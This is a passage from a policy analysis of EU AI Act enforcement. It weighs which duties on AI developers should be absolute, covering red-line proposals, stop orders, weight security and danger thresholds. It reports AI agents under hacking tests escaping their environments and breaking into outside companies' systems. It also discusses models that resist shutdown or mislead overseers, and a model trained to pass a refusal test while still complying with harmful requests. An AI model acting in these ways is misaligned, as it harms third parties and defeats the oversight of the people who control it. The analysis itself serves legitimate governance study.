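Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The breach would then come before the escape, so the rule could also cover a developer whose model happened not to escape. The Commission would have to show that the duty to assess risk applies while a model is still in the laboratory, which the four lawmakers deny. The exemption may be weaker where a company already sells the model it is testing.

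OpenAI and Anthropic could also object that the break-ins they disclosed in July happened before the Commission's powers began on 2 August. The duties already applied to newer models, but a court might have to decide whether the Commission can fine a developer for conduct before that date.

### Dialogue or early penalties

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that, before the new enforcement powers began, a Commission official said the AI Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. It also describes an open letter in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the system's credibility depended on a willingness to impose penalties where appropriate.

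Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted officials to focus on the few developers of the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks just because there had been no visible warning. The six months from 2 August end on 2 February 2027, so formal proceedings in December or January would fall within that period, but a fine almost certainly would not.

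The Commission also treats companies differently depending on whether they signed its code of practice. In its guidelines, it promises signatories greater trust and says it will mainly check whether they keep their commitments under the code. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, while Meta has not. OpenAI and Anthropic still received binding requests, so the Commission evidently regards signing as a reason to start gently, not as protection from enforcement.

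Dialogue has had some success, in that both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before they told the public. They might not have done so if they had expected an immediate fine. But informal contact did not give officials adequate documents or a complete list of incidents, which supports using binding requests early. It is weaker evidence for early fines, because a company that expects a fine may be more careful about what it volunteers.

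Limited staffing also favours a narrow focus. Touzet estimated that about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The compliance team has roughly one person for each of the more than 30 companies to be questioned. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

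Political pressure may encourage delay. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Kydland and Prescott's argument for binding rules applies here, because a trade dispute does immediate harm while the benefit of deterring the next developer comes later.

Outsiders have limited means of making the European Commission act on a suspected breach. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that the public complaints tool excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on such a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and insiders can report anonymously. A business that a model has attacked can use neither route unless it also belongs to one of those groups.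 It can still write to the Commission or go to the press, but the Commission decides what to do next.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct a problem to outnumber large fines in the first year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine. His forecast would match the experience of American nuclear regulation.

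### The July tests under two kinds of duty

Under the AI Act's graded system, the Commission would have to show that the Act covered the tests and that the developer had broken a duty, for example by failing to assess or reduce a systemic risk. To fine the developer, it would also have to show intent or negligence.

OpenAI's case looks more serious than Anthropic's on the public facts. Its models attacked an outside company for days, and the victim noticed before OpenAI did. If the attorneys general are right about the earlier warnings, negligence would be easier to prove. In OpenAI's favour, it told the Commission before it told the public. Anthropic could argue that its partner caused the mistake, but the Commission might reply that a careful developer would have checked the partner's work before letting its models attack anything. Graded enforcement could reasonably end in a substantial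 fine for OpenAI and, for Anthropic, a smaller fine or only an order to improve its checks.

If the law had contained an absolute obligation that no model under test may enter an outside system without the owner's permission, both companies would have broken it. Officials could have established the violations in July from the companies' own statements, without asking how good OpenAI's monitoring was or who set up Anthropic's test, and without months of questions about risk assessment.

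If that duty carried a flat penalty of €10 million for each organisation breached, Anthropic would owe €30 million for its three break-ins, while OpenAI would owe €10 million for Hugging Face, even though that attack involved more than 700 agents. The attorneys general also cited a report that OpenAI's agent had accessed four other services. If officials could prove that, OpenAI would owe €50 million. The fine would depend on how many organisations the models entered, regardless of how much damage they did or how careless the developer had been. A graded fine would let officials consider those facts after finding a breach, while keeping the duty absolute.

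Lawmakers could also make a specific response mandatory, such as a ban on further hacking tests until the developer proves that it can contain its models. The attorneys general asked OpenAI for much the same thing. But developers use these tests to learn what a model can do, so banning them while still allowing the model's release could leave the public less safe. The law would have to block the release until the developer could test the model safely.

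## Which AI obligations should be absolute?

One candidate for an absolute obligation is a rule that no model under test may access a third party's computer without permission. Scientists, campaigners and United Nations officials have proposed many others, usually calling them "red lines". Few of these proposals are precise enough to enforce, and most existing AI bans cover other dangers.

### From Beijing to the United Nations

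In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of conferences on the gravest risks from AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
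- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of these lines

Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the signatories included the leading computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the group presented its list of red lines to senior Chinese officials, who reacted with enthusiasm. That reaction does not commit the Chinese government to passing a law.

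Four of the five lines depend on a word of degree: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". A regulator would have to decide how much help with a weapon is substantial before ruling that a model had crossed the line. Under the statement, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, specifies that developers must demonstrate this to their national authorities.

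The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that, within a year, groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. The signatories asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve evaluations. These are mostly defensive measures, which governments can take without agreeing on what to forbid.

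The widest appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both civil-society groups, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. The signatories also include the European lawmaker Brando Benifei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic signed as an organisation, but the Chinese developer Z.ai did.

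The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing any specific one. They include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and developing systems that people couldn't immediately shut down if they lost control of them. The campaign leaves the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats. The signatories therefore agree that some red lines should exist, which is much easier than agreeing on what they should be.

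Experts at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, tried to be more specific. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas that emerged from their discussions, including the manipulation of children, loss of control, and lethal autonomous weapons. The specific limits proposed within those areas had notable support but not full consensus.

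In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also asked the countries that develop AI or supply its developers to agree on international red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI which escapes its testing environment is "too powerful". If a government made that view law, several existing models would not comply.

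Secretary-General António Guterres made a softer request in November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of evaluating risk and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He wants countries to develop that framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A framework for managing risks could consist entirely of qualified duties, and his timetable ends well after the campaign's deadline.

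### Objections to red lines

Governments have discussed one proposed red line, on weapons that select and attack people without human control, for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists accuse Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language, although most countries supported work towards a treaty. Armies want these weapons, so governments may be more willing to restrict a commercial chatbot. But many of the dangerous capabilities on the IDAIS list, such as hacking, also have military uses.

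Other sceptics doubt that an international agreement could work even if most countries wanted one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of their arguments. Anton Leicht thinks no international instrument can bind a US government that regards control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He advises countries without frontier developers to regulate how people use AI instead. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, argue that binding coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

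Supporters reply that rival powers have agreed to ban dangerous technologies before. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. It also notes that smaller countries wrote the landmine treaty without the largest military powers. The landmine treaty is a weak precedent for frontier AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most frontier developers are based. The chemical weapons treaty is more encouraging, but its inspectors could count and weigh what they were looking for.

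*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, supports red lines but raises the most serious technical difficulty with them. It distinguishes bans on what people do with AI from bans on what an AI system itself does. For the second kind, it calls for developers to prove in advance that the system will comply, even when users try to trick it. It concedes that developers of current language models "probably" can't prove this.

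The essay concludes that developers should then design safer systems, just as the builder of a nuclear plant must meet the safety standard even if it doesn't yet know how. Taken literally, this would keep every current frontier model off the market. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must allow some chance that a model will break the rule and specify how large that chance may be.

### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

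Schwab and colleagues also tested whether existing national rules could form the basis of a treaty. They searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. As of 30 July 2026, these documents contained 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI.

Of these, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with about five of the 24 bans on capabilities. A regulator can test a model for a forbidden capability before its release, but it can usually enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it.

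The researchers used the wording of each prohibition to classify it as an absolute ban, a conditional ban, a moratorium, or a restriction that limits an activity without forbidding it. They found that 90% of the EU's 29 prohibitions, or about 26, are conditional.

A conditional ban can still be an absolute obligation if its conditions only limit what it covers and don't excuse a breach. The exceptions for police facial recognition work this way. Other conditions, such as the new safeguards test for image generators, require judging what is reasonable. The 90% figure is therefore evidence that European lawmakers normally attach conditions to their bans, but not that they excuse companies for breaking them.

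Across twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues counted 39 absolute bans, 27 of which specify no way of detecting a breach. Many of these are in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary police work. That may be enough for a fake intimate image, which the victim may discover and report, but not for a dangerous capability in a model that only its developer can examine. Only about eight of the 127 prohibitions specify a monitor other than the company or person under the ban.

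The most serious dangers have the fewest rules. The researchers found only one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking. No prohibition specifies the capability level at which it takes effect. Several governments worry about losing control of AI, but they have written very different rules. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, while an Australian state's assessment framework mentions real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication.

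These counts cover the text of the rules, not their enforcement. They also leave out the United States, China and all military and national-security law, where some of the missing bans may be. But they show that drafters of a treaty on dangerous capabilities would have few national laws to copy.

### Five tests

Neither the campaigns nor the existing laws offer a general way to decide which duties should be absolute. The five tests below are a synthesis of the arguments and cases in the earlier sections, and no regulator or legislature has adopted them as a set. An obligation is a better candidate for absolute form the more of them it passes:

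1. An official can establish a breach without a judgement of degree. A gauge shows whether a reactor has exceeded its pressure limit, but no instrument shows whether a model has gained "undue" influence.
2. The developer has the power to comply. The Post Office, for example, had no way to find the hidden flaw in its postman's brake.
3. A breach risks irreversible harm, or prevents the regulator from seeing a danger or acting on it.
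4. Lawmakers can write the exceptions in advance, as they did for reactor operators in an emergency.
5. Society can bear the cost when the rule blocks something safe. When the Delaney clause removed a harmless dye from lipstick, people lost very little, but farmers could have lost dozens of pesticides.

The most important tests for an absolute duty are whether a breach is clear and whether the company is able to comply. A company that can't tell what counts as a breach, or can't avoid one, would be punished for bad luck under an absolute duty. A duty with lower stakes, such as meeting a filing deadline, can still be absolute if it is easy to obey. The tests don't determine the penalty, so breaking an absolute duty might still bring only a warning.

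| Obligation | Clear breach? | Power to comply? | Irreversible harm or lost oversight? | Exceptions known in advance? | Bearable cost of error? | Suggested form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers to regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absolute |
| Obeying a stop order | Yes | Yes, for copies it controls | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Absolute |
| Incident-reporting deadlines | Yes, with a fixed period | Yes, from discovery | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Absolute |
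| Securing model weights | Only for specific controls | Not against every thief | Yes | Partly | Yes, for specific controls | Absolute for specific controls, otherwise qualified |
| Keeping agents within authorised systems | Usually | Yes in isolated tests, not always in products | Sometimes | Partly | Yes in tests, doubtful in products | Absolute for hacking tests, qualified for products |
| No release above a danger threshold without safeguards | Only with a defined test | Yes, by waiting | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Absolute above a measured limit, qualified below it |
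| Banned uses | Depends on the ban | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Absolute |

### Truth, stop orders, deadlines and banned uses

The duty not to knowingly mislead a regulator should be absolute. A developer can always obey it, because it knows whether it believes its own answer, and the regulator depends on those answers to enforce every other rule. An absolute duty to be correct would be a mistake. European officials complained after the July break-ins that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If every error were a breach, developers would answer slowly and say as little as possible. A better rule would forbid lies and hidden records, even when the truth would hurt the company, and require developers to correct honest mistakes as soon as they find them.

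The main exception to this duty already exists in EU competition law, where the European Commission can demand documents and facts from a company but can't force it to admit that it broke the law. An AI law could set the same limit and still prohibit lying.

Even if stop orders are absolute, the regulator can consider the hospitals and businesses that depend on a model before issuing one. Once the order is issued, the developer must obey it unless a court suspends it, in the same way that a British company must comply with an improvement notice. If developers could decide for themselves whether an order was worth obeying, the regulator would have to justify it a second time while the model kept running.

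The main argument against an absolute duty to stop is that the regulator may be wrong. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose about $220 million in sales if an order stopped all its products for four days, and its customers might lose more. A right to a court hearing within two days would limit that damage better than a right to ignore the order. Lawmakers could also allow a short, supervised wind-down for users such as hospitals.

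No developer can recall weights that it has already published, so the duty can cover only the copies it controls. A ban on systems that nobody can shut down, one of the examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, would go further. It could stop developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models, because they could never shut down every copy. People who value open models would see that as a serious loss, and a legislature should decide the question openly rather than leave it implicit in a rule about shutdown.

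Few governments have set deadlines for reporting incidents, though such deadlines should be easy to write. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of incident report, but only six of them set a deadline in hours or days. The AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models is not among the six because it requires a report "without undue delay", although the code of practice sets a schedule for its signatories.

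Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period. That is slightly overstated, since a court could still decide that waiting six months was undue. But the court would have to judge how much delay was too much, and a developer could spend a long time arguing that it needed another week. A law could instead require a brief notice within 72 hours of discovery and a full report within 30 days. The first notice would often contain errors, so the developer should be free to correct it without penalty. A late report about a minor incident does little harm, which is a reason to keep the fine small, but the deadline should still be specific.

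Some banned uses of AI are easier to identify than others. An inspector can find out whether a company scraped faces indiscriminately from the internet, but a ban on manipulation that causes "significant harm" leads to arguments about how much harm is significant. A company can comply with either ban by not using AI in that way. Lawmakers can reasonably forbid social scoring as an affront to people's rights, even if it would save money and do no irreversible harm. A ban may outlast the reasons for it, as the Delaney clause did, so lawmakers should be able to amend the list of banned uses faster than Congress amended that law.

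### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can keep them forever, and the developer alone chooses how to protect them. This is a strong argument for holding the developer responsible for every theft, whatever precautions it took. That responsibility might also lead it to adopt defences that no inspector had thought to require.

But no company can guarantee that it will keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. An absolute duty to prevent theft could also lead a developer to hide a theft if the regulator was unlikely to discover it. The government would then lose critical time to prepare for misuse of the stolen model.

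Specific precautions avoid this problem. The law could require approval from two people for every export of the weights, a record of every copy and a report within hours of any suspected theft. A developer can comply with all three, and an inspector can check them. A qualified duty could cover other defences, since attackers' methods will change faster than a statute. The rules would need an exception for developers that deliberately publish their weights, where the law allows it.

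### Agents that leave their boundaries

An AI agent is harder to control than an ordinary program because its user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Reed and colleagues explain that an agent may recruit other AI systems, some of them untrustworthy, or break through restrictions that block its goal. They add that the law doesn't usually make people absolutely responsible for their human agents or for faulty machines. Liability depends on which failures people could have foreseen and what they did to prevent them.

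Even rare failures add up over many tasks, which is a good argument against an absolute duty for agents in everyday use. Suppose an agent enters a system without permission once in every million tasks, and customers give it ten million tasks a day. Its developer would break the law ten times a day, and the only sure way to comply would be to withdraw the product. Officials would probably overlook most of the breaches, as factory inspectors overlooked exposed grinding wheels.

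The meaning of "authorised" is also uncertain on the open internet. Reading a public web page needs no special permission, and using a stolen password is plainly an intrusion, but it is unclear whether an agent is authorised to follow a private link that somebody posted by mistake. A qualified duty would let the regulator consider whether the developer had limited what the agent could reach, watched for intrusions and stopped them quickly.

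Hacking tests are different because the developer controls the environment and has good reason to expect an attack. The developer can disconnect the test computers from the internet and delay the test until an outside engineer has confirmed that they are isolated. It can therefore obey an absolute ban on entering other people's systems during such a test.

Developers can object that even specialists fail to contain agents. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. An absolute rule might have put the government's own testers in breach. Repeated failures by experts suggest that compliance is difficult, but they also show that a promise to be careful gives outsiders little protection.

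Isolation would make some tests less realistic, because a model could not look up information or use online tools as a real attacker would. Lawmakers could allow connections to named systems whose owners had agreed in writing. The remaining loss of realism seems acceptable if the alternative is testing on people who never agreed to it. The duty should also apply to government testers, or companies could reasonably call it unfair.

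### Releases above a danger threshold

The best argument for an absolute rule against releasing a model above a danger threshold without safeguards is that a developer can always decline to release a model, even if it can't make it safe. For the same reason, supporters of red lines aren't troubled by the lack of proof that current models are safe. They see uncertainty about a catastrophic danger as a reason to wait, and they think the developer should bear the burden of the delay.

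Opponents can answer that nobody knows where to put the threshold. A "human uplift" test measures help with weapons directly, by comparing what people can do with and without a model. Only two documents in the twenty-jurisdiction study mention such tests. A threshold set too low could keep a useful medical model from doctors for months, while one set too high would give a dangerous model official approval.

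Even a well-run test can leave doubt about whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a law restricts any model that helps at least 30% of beginners complete a harmless imitation of a dangerous laboratory task. If 15 of 50 volunteers succeed, the result is 30%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 43%. With 400 volunteers, the range would narrow to about 26% to 34%. Larger trials take more time and money, and a developer might release several models before a trial ended.

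The law can make a breach clear by basing the duty on the test result instead of the unknown true rate. An independent evaluator would have to choose and run the test, since a developer could otherwise pick an easy one or stop after a favourable result. The rule would still restrict some safe models and miss some dangerous ones, but everyone would know in advance what result would block a release.

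As a further improvement, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests defining clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then narrowing the grey area between them. In the example, a model that scored below 10% could go on sale without special safeguards, while one that scored 30% or more would first need every safeguard on a published list. Between those figures, the developer would have a qualified duty to reduce the risk, and the regulator could consider how useful the model was. As researchers improved the tests, officials could move the boundaries closer together.

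The required safeguards need to be defined as carefully as the threshold. If a law forbids release without "adequate" safeguards, the regulator still has to judge how much protection is enough, even though the ban is worded as an absolute. A requirement that the model refuse at least 99% of the requests in the official test set is easier to enforce, but a developer could train its model to pass that test while it still complies with other harmful requests. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to keep the test requests secret and change them often.

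### The AI Act's duty to suspend

Article 26(5) of the AI Act imposes a firm duty even when the danger is uncertain. It applies to deployers of high-risk systems, such as an employer that uses software to sort job applications. If the employer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

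Reed and colleagues call the employer's duty to suspend a risky system absolute, and cost can't excuse a failure to do so. But the article takes its definition of "risk" from EU product-safety law, where it means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A tribunal may therefore have to decide what was reasonable before it knows whether the duty arose.

Suppose the software recommends 20% of the men who apply for a job and 17% of the women. With 100 applicants of each sex, a gap of three percentage points could easily be chance. With 5,000 of each, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap, although a difference in qualifications still might. The article doesn't specify how many applications the employer needs to examine or how large a gap gives it reason to stop.

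The employer may also lack the information it needs. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their systems' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and that customers often don't know those weaknesses. An employer that never looked at its results might find no reason to suspend the system. Article 26(5) reduces this problem by also requiring deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so the quality of those instructions matters a great deal.

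The deployer can switch off the system, and a few days without recruitment software do little harm. But if an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls and its staff can't handle the calls alone, suspending the software might endanger more people than the suspected fault. Reactor operators may depart from their licence in an emergency to protect the public, but Article 26(5) contains no similar exception.

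The July amendments postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest. Standards bodies could use that time to define clearer triggers, such as a specified gap in selection rates over a set number of applications. Deployers would have to suspend the software when a trigger was met, and the general duty would still cover unforeseen dangers.
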